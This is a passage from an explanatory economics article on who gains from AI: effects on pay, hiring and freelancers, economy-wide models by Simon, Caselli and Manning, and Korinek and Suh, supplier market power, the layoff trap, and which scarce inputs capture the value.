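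Chatbot users earned more than similar workers who didn't use them, by about 9 per cent if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4 per cent if not. But the gap was just as large before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard compared how each group's pay changed after that date. By December 2024 the two groups' earnings and hours had changed by almost exactly the same amount, and the researchers could rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent. They found the same result for daily users and for people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

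Two per cent of pay is small, but so was the time saved. In an earlier version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated that workers saved 3 per cent of their working time on average, and ruled out a pay effect above 1 per cent. On those figures, workers received at most a third of the value of the time they saved. The later limit of 2 per cent would allow up to two thirds.

Most of the rest probably went to employers as extra work. Among chatbot users, 85 per cent said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent took longer breaks. Some of those tasks exist only because of AI. Teachers, including those who have never used a chatbot, now check whether pupils wrote their own homework. An employer gains little when an hour saved on lesson plans goes to detecting cheating. The study can't show whether employers made more money, because its company accounts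 end in 2022.

Makridis and Johnston object that collective agreements, which cover about 82 per cent of Danish workers but only some 12 per cent of Americans, may keep Danish pay from changing. This is a reasonable concern for teachers, but it is less convincing for software developers and marketing staff, who negotiate their own pay, because Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on their pay either. However, comparing AI users with non-users would miss any change in pay that reached both groups.

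### Pay and hiring in other studies

American estimates disagree on whether AI has helped or hurt pay. Makridis and Johnston found that hourly wages were about 1 per cent higher by 2023–24 in industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI, and that graduates gained about three times as much as others. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the asset manager Apollo, compared 321 occupations using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. It found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in the most exposed occupations after 2023, with no effect on employment, and concluded that firms were taking the gain by holding down pay.

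That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Edlich and Slok put the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, a very large effect for a technology that most firms had barely begun to use. Their reported fall of 24.3 per cent for service workers is even harder to believe. Pay in many manual jobs rose unusually fast after the pandemic, so pay in exposed office jobs could have fallen behind for reasons unrelated to AI.

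Two other studies found that employment fell instead. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other workers, while pay had hardly changed. An August 2026 paper by the same researchers put the gap at 19 per cent.

Denmark's central bank found a similar pattern at the firm level. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its own earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11 per cent further below trend than at firms without AI. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but didn't lay off more. Wages didn't change.

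If those firms produced as much as before with fewer people, their owners gained. But about half of the adopters said AI wasn't yet profitable, and a firm may also hire less because it is losing customers. Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm that plans to stay small may adopt AI for that reason. They attribute only about a quarter of the job losses in exposed industries to adoption.

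Humlum and Vestergaard, by contrast, found no change in employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Their data stop a year earlier and rely on workers to report what their employer does, which may account for some of the difference. The central bank's results suggest that employers that adopt AI are more likely to leave vacancies unfilled than to change existing staff's pay, and the American payroll records fit that explanation. If so, people who haven't yet been hired are the most likely to lose.

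### When a skill becomes common

AI often helps the least experienced workers most. Imas reports a study of 5,172 customer support staff at a software company, in which an AI assistant increased the number of problems they resolved per hour by about 15 per cent. Newer staff improved by 30 to 35 per cent, while the best staff hardly improved. An employer who can get nearly the same work from a beginner has less reason to pay extra for experience.

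Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, explain in a formal model why the gap may later widen again. They separate implementation, which is carrying out a piece of work well, from judgment, which includes spotting what is worth doing. In the simplest version, a worker improves a product repeatedly until no further improvement comes to mind. If γ (gamma) is the chance of finding another improvement each time and M is what each one is worth after the effort of making it, the expected value of the work is:

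γM / (1 − γ)

Suppose one worker is quick but has few ideas, with M at $100 and γ at 0.5, and another is slow but has many, with M at $25 and γ at 0.8. Each produces $100 of value. An AI tool then does most of the implementation, raising M to $120 for the first worker and $110 for the second. The first now produces $120 of value and the second $440. Pay for quick, accurate work falls towards what a beginner with the tool earns, while good judgment becomes worth more.

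The model takes the value of each improvement as given, which is reasonable when one worker has a new tool but not when all workers do. Freelancers would be affected first, because they have no salary to steady their income. Suppose a freelance writer charges $200 for an article that takes five hours, or $40 an hour. If AI halves the time, the writer earns $80 an hour until other writers with the same tool undercut the price. At $100 an article, the writer is back at $40 an hour and needs twice as many commissions to fill the week. Clients will order that many only if the elasticity of demand is about 1.

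Book publishing is an example of what can happen when AI makes writing easier. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found, according to Imas, that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 and that their average quality fell. Quality rose among the thousand most successful new titles in each category each month, though not among the top hundred. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that readers' surplus could eventually rise by 25 to 50 per cent. But if readers spend the same amount on new books as before, the average new title earns two thirds less. Readers and a few good authors gain, while most newcomers earn very little.

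Employees can also benefit by moving into work that used to require more training. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely than others to have changed occupation since ChatGPT came out, especially into IT support and office work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Much of that gain may be unrelated to AI, since people usually change occupation for better pay. The researchers found no such movement into teaching or accounting, where newcomers need years of formal education.

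People already in IT support and office jobs now face more competition from newcomers. Through the end of 2024, though, the 11 occupations together still accounted for about a fifth of Denmark's hours and earnings, as they had before ChatGPT.

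## Which inputs stay scarce if AI spreads everywhere

If AI cuts costs in most industries at once, wages and the prices of most goods will move together, and workers whose pay changes will also benefit from lower prices as customers. A clerk whose pay falls by 5 per cent can still buy more than before if the things she buys become 10 per cent cheaper.

Models of the whole economy include both effects. In most of them, the gain goes to the owners of whatever input producers can't get more of, as it went to landowners in Herdt and Cochrane's model. Economists disagree about which input that will be.

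### The case that workers gain

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1965 that labour stays scarce as automation spreads. Digitopoly's blog post *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) explains his argument, which began with horses. When demand for horses fell, their numbers soon fell too, but the number of people doesn't depend on how many workers employers want. Simon imagined an economy that makes a single good, which people can either consume or invest. In it, competition leaves no profit, so the price of each unit equals the cost of the labour and capital used to make it.

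Suppose the good is corn, and growing a bushel takes three minutes of work and half a bushel of seed, which the farmer buys a season ahead. The seed stands for machines and all other capital. With r as the interest rate, each bushel pays for:

wage × hours of work + (1 + r) × seed = 1

At 5 per cent interest the seed costs 0.525 bushels. That leaves 0.475 for three minutes of work, or 9.5 bushels an hour. The table compares this method with three new ones:

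| Method | Minutes of work per bushel | Seed per bushel | Hourly wage at 5% interest | Hourly wage at 10% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 3 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Half the work | 1.5 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| Half the seed | 3 | 0.25 | 14.75 | 14.5 |
| Half the work, more seed | 1.5 | 0.7 | 10.6 | 9.2 |

When savers will provide as much seed as farmers want at 5 per cent interest, every new method raises the wage, even one that needs half as many workers per bushel. Farmers who adopt new methods want to expand, so they have to compete for the same workers, but they don't have to compete for seed.

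Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, reached the same conclusion for an economy with many goods and many kinds of worker. They assumed that doubling all inputs doubles output, that markets are competitive, and that the interest rate stays constant. For a single good, a 2017 version of the paper by Caselli and Manning contains a short proof. Total wages equal output minus the cost of materials and capital:

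total wages = output − materials − (r + δ) × capital

δ (delta) is the share of capital that wears out each year. A better technology produces more from the same inputs. Firms then add capital until the last machine just covers its cost, so the added machines don't reduce workers' pay, and the whole gain from the original improvement goes to wages.

In an economy with many goods, the average wage is sure to rise as long as machines and other investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. If they do, owners of existing machines take part of the gain. Caselli and Manning cite data showing that investment goods have been getting relatively cheaper. Even if they became relatively more expensive, at least one kind of worker must gain, and all workers gain if people can move freely between occupations. But workers' share of national income can still fall, because the amount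 of capital may grow faster than wages.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) points out that farming employed 80 to 90 per cent of Americans in the 18th century and now employs under 2 per cent. Real income per worker is about 25 times higher, and workers still receive about two thirds of national income. The essay argues that this is because spending moves to whatever machines do badly. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs about $4, and much of the difference pays people to transport, process and sell the corn.

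### When capital is scarce too

Simon thought technology could lower wages if it needed so much capital that interest rates rose sharply. For example, if the last method in the table increases demand for seed enough to push the interest rate from 5 to 10 per cent, the wage falls from 9.5 bushels to 9.2, and savers collect the difference. Farmers still use the new method, because at 10 per cent the old one would cover a wage of only 9 bushels.

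Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo have built a model in which this happens. Commenting on the Digitopoly post, Moll said they had overturned the result by assuming that savers provide more capital only for a higher return. Automation then raises the return on wealth, which benefits people who already own a lot of it. Slides in the Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact* add that workers in this case suffer from too little investment, not too much.

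The danger is greatest with machines that are only slightly better than people because, AI Frontiers warns, they take jobs without making goods much cheaper. In the table, the wage stays well above 9.5 bushels even at 10 per cent interest when a method halves the work without extra seed, but not when it replaces labour with a lot of expensive capital.

### When AI can do nearly every task

Caselli and Manning's argument depends on labour being the input that nobody can multiply. They accept that robots identical to people would remove this limit, and that wages would then fall to zero along with all prices. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies what happens before robots reach that point.

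In one model, producing anything takes many tasks, which differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computing, and that limit rises over time. The tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so the ones that only people can do limit total output, and people earn a lot for doing them.

The table shows a simple case in which a machine does as much of a task as a person and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. A wage of 1 is what a person would earn with no machines.

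| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 4 machines per worker | Wage with 16 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.51 | 1.55 |
| 60% | 2.56 | 4.80 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 6.25 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 2.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines make everything plentiful except the work left to people. As automation continues, too many workers crowd into too few tasks. With four machines per worker, machines can cover at most 80 per cent of the tasks. If more tasks than that can be automated, some people have to do work that a machine could do equally well, and their wage equals the rent on a machine. With 16 machines per worker, the limit is about 94 per cent. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Wages can collapse before AI can do every task, and recover if investment catches up.

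If AI eventually does every task, no amount of capital raises wages. In the bottom row, an economy with 16 machines per worker produces 17 units per worker and pays each worker 1 unit. Output grows about ten times as fast in Korinek and Suh's full-automation scenarios as in their business-as-usual scenario, where *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts growth at about 2 per cent a year.

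Both groups of economists are right about the cases they describe. Which case applies depends mainly on whether people keep some tasks that machines can't do, and whether investment grows fast enough to keep those tasks scarce.

### When a supplier with market power sells the AI

Caselli and Manning also assume competition, and they note that wages could fall if new technology let firms raise prices further above cost. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) studied a country that imports AI from a single foreign supplier, so the fees its firms pay leave the country. They suggest that their model may also apply to a country that produces its own AI, if the profits don't circulate widely.

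Suppose one sector adopts AI and stops using unskilled workers, who move to the other sector and push wages down there. A worker's pay falls from $100 to $80, and half of her spending goes on goods from the sector that adopted AI. If the supplier sells AI at cost and those goods become 30 per cent cheaper, the shopping that used to cost her $100 now costs $85, so her $80 buys what about $94 used to buy. If the supplier's fees take nearly all of the saving and the goods become only 2 per cent cheaper, her $80 buys what about $81 used to buy.

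Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm". Normally, a more expensive machine helps the workers it replaced, because firms hire some of them back. Here firms either use AI or they don't, so a higher fee brings back no jobs until it is high enough to make firms give up AI.

The cost of the old method limits what an AI supplier can charge, as ordinary seed limited what Monsanto could charge. Layoffs can lower that limit by reducing wages. Suppose a firm can handle a customer's call with unskilled staff for $5, or with AI for $1 of skilled labour plus the supplier's fee. The supplier can charge up to $4. If layoffs cut unskilled pay by a fifth, the old method costs $4 a call and the maximum fee falls to $3.

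A supplier can also charge each firm a fixed fee for access, which leaves room for fewer firms and gives customers less choice. If a government caps only the price per use, the supplier can raise the access fee instead, so Athey and Scott Morton recommend regulating both. The harm depends on market power, and AI developers have recently been cutting prices to compete. The model better describes what would happen if one of them pulled well ahead.

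### Taxing the supplier's profit

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models three kinds of worker, assuming that a country's own workers build its AI. Customer service staff and routine coders compete with AI, and their pay falls even though the economy grows. Doctors and teachers use AI without competing with it, and their pay rises in line with GDP. Machine learning engineers are needed to build AI, and their pay rises faster than GDP.

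A monopolist would sell less AI at a higher price than competing firms would, so the workers AI replaces would lose less, but the economy would also produce less. Jackson and Kanik found that a tax on the monopolist's profit would raise too little to restore those workers to their old standard of living when AI first spreads, but enough later on.

The reason is probably that early profits are tiny. Profit is the margin on each unit multiplied by the number of units, and both are close to zero when AI is barely cheaper than a person. But the fall in pay affects everyone whose job AI could do, including those who keep their jobs. If the supplier makes $1 on each of 100 units while 1,000 workers lose $1 each, the profit is $100 and the loss is $1,000. If the margin, the number of units and each worker's loss all grow tenfold, both totals reach $10,000.

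In the early years the government would also have to tax the engineers. If it only wants to prevent losses, it can eventually lower that tax rate again, because the engineers' pay grows so much. If it wants everyone to gain equally, it has to keep raising the rate. A country that imports its AI has a harder problem, because its government may be unable to tax the supplier's profit abroad.

### Firms that automate to take each other's customers

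Cochrane's farmers had to adopt new tools to keep up with one another, but their customers' incomes didn't depend on those tools. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies firms whose customers include the workers they lay off.

Suppose a worker earns $100 and AI can do her job for $30, so a firm saves $70 by replacing her. She recovers 30 per cent of her lost pay from a new job or benefits, and she spends half her income on this industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten firms share those sales equally, the firm that laid her off loses only $3.50. Each firm weighs its $70 saving against a $3.50 loss, while the owners as a group would weigh it against $35. Every firm therefore automates more than the owners would collectively choose, even if they all understand the effect on sales. A monopolist would not, because it would bear the whole loss.

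Better AI makes the problem worse through what Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place. Suppose four firms each sell 100 units at $1. One adopts an AI that replaces some of its workers and raises its output to 125 units. If customers still spend $400 in total, the price falls to about 94 cents, and the adopter takes in $118 while the others take in $94 each. Once the other three adopt the AI too, the price falls to 80 cents and each firm is back at $100. If the laid-off workers now spend $20 less, each firm takes in $95.

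Firms automate too much in the basic model because owners spend none of their income on the industry's goods and workers who lose their jobs recover only part of their pay. If those workers recovered all of it, firms would automate by the right amount, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. With the figures above, the problem would also disappear if owners spent at least half of their profits in the industry. Allowing wages to fall or new firms to enter doesn't remove it.

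Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider their single-industry model cautious, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. But owners may spend or invest their profits in other industries, which adds to sales there. In Caselli and Manning's account, people spend what they save from lower prices on other things, which creates jobs. In a model from *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), extra demand makes up for most of what exposed workers lose, but only part of AI's profits returns as consumer spending because a small group owns most of the shares.

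Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also caution that the Red Queen effect doesn't mean better AI makes people poorer overall. They measure the effect in dollars, and each dollar buys more when prices fall. In the example, customers used to spend $400 on 400 units and now spend $380 on 500. Falling profits during large layoffs would be a sign of the trap, but they say this hasn't happened on the necessary scale.

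To keep firms from automating too much, they propose taxing each automated task by the amount other firms lose from it, which is $31.50 in the example with ten firms. A profit tax like Jackson and Kanik's could compensate workers, but it wouldn't slow automation, because the choice that gives a firm the most profit before tax also gives it the most after tax.

### What each input would need in order to gain

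**Land** under homes and offices gains value if cheap AI leaves people with more money to bid for it. Suppose a household spends $40 of every $100 on things AI can make, $30 on its location and $30 on everything else. If AI goods become so much cheaper that it spends only $22 on them, it has $18 to spare. If half of that goes to location, and nobody can create more good locations, rent rises to $39. If the household instead buys so many more AI goods that it still spends $40 on them, rent stays the same. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) derives this rule for an economy in which AI goods compete with land for people's money. Land therefore gains when people buy only a little more as AI goods get cheaper, whereas Iowa corn land gained when people bought much more as corn got cheaper. The gain also requires that builders can't get around the shortage with taller buildings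 or new suburbs, and that remote work doesn't make location less important.

**Energy** suppliers gain for as long as demand for power grows faster than companies can build power stations and lines. More efficient chips slow that growth. If a chip does twice as much work per kilowatt-hour, AI use has to more than double before data centres need more electricity. For the gain to last for decades, the shortage would have to come from something that nobody can produce, such as a mineral. Korinek and Suh found that a permanent shortage of this kind would eventually stop growth and make wages collapse, because each extra machine or worker would have less of the scarce input to work with. They expect computing power to earn high returns only until companies have built enough of it.

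Labour as a whole gains if people keep enough tasks that AI can't do and investment keeps pace with automation, but particular workers need a skill that AI can't copy. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives an example in which six coders each earn about 1.5, six times what they could earn outside the industry, because there are no more coders to hire. Running a copy of an AI costs 1, so no firm would pay a coder more than 1 if the copy could do everything a coder does. The example also has two coordinators who are poor at both coding and writing but earn 2.4 because they help larger teams work well. Imas, Koh and Legg think AI agents are still fairly poor at working together, which would explain why firms want experienced managers. The managers' advantage would shrink if the agents improved.

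**Licences** become more valuable if the law still requires a licensed person to do the work and demand grows a lot as the service gets cheaper. If AI lets each lawyer handle twice as many court cases but clients bring only 50% more, a quarter of lawyers' time will be unused, and their fees will probably fall even though nobody else may do the work. A limit on the number of licences helps their owners only if it still restricts supply after AI has made each owner more productive.

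**Trust** becomes more valuable if people want a particular person or firm to be responsible, even when a machine does the work equally well. Korinek and Suh describe "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society may choose to reserve for people. They found that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when AI could do everything, but customers would have to keep paying for a human when a machine was cheaper. Trust in a firm works differently because one well-known company could use AI to serve far more customers than it does now. A few trusted firms might then gain a great deal, while the smaller firms that used to serve those customers lost their business.
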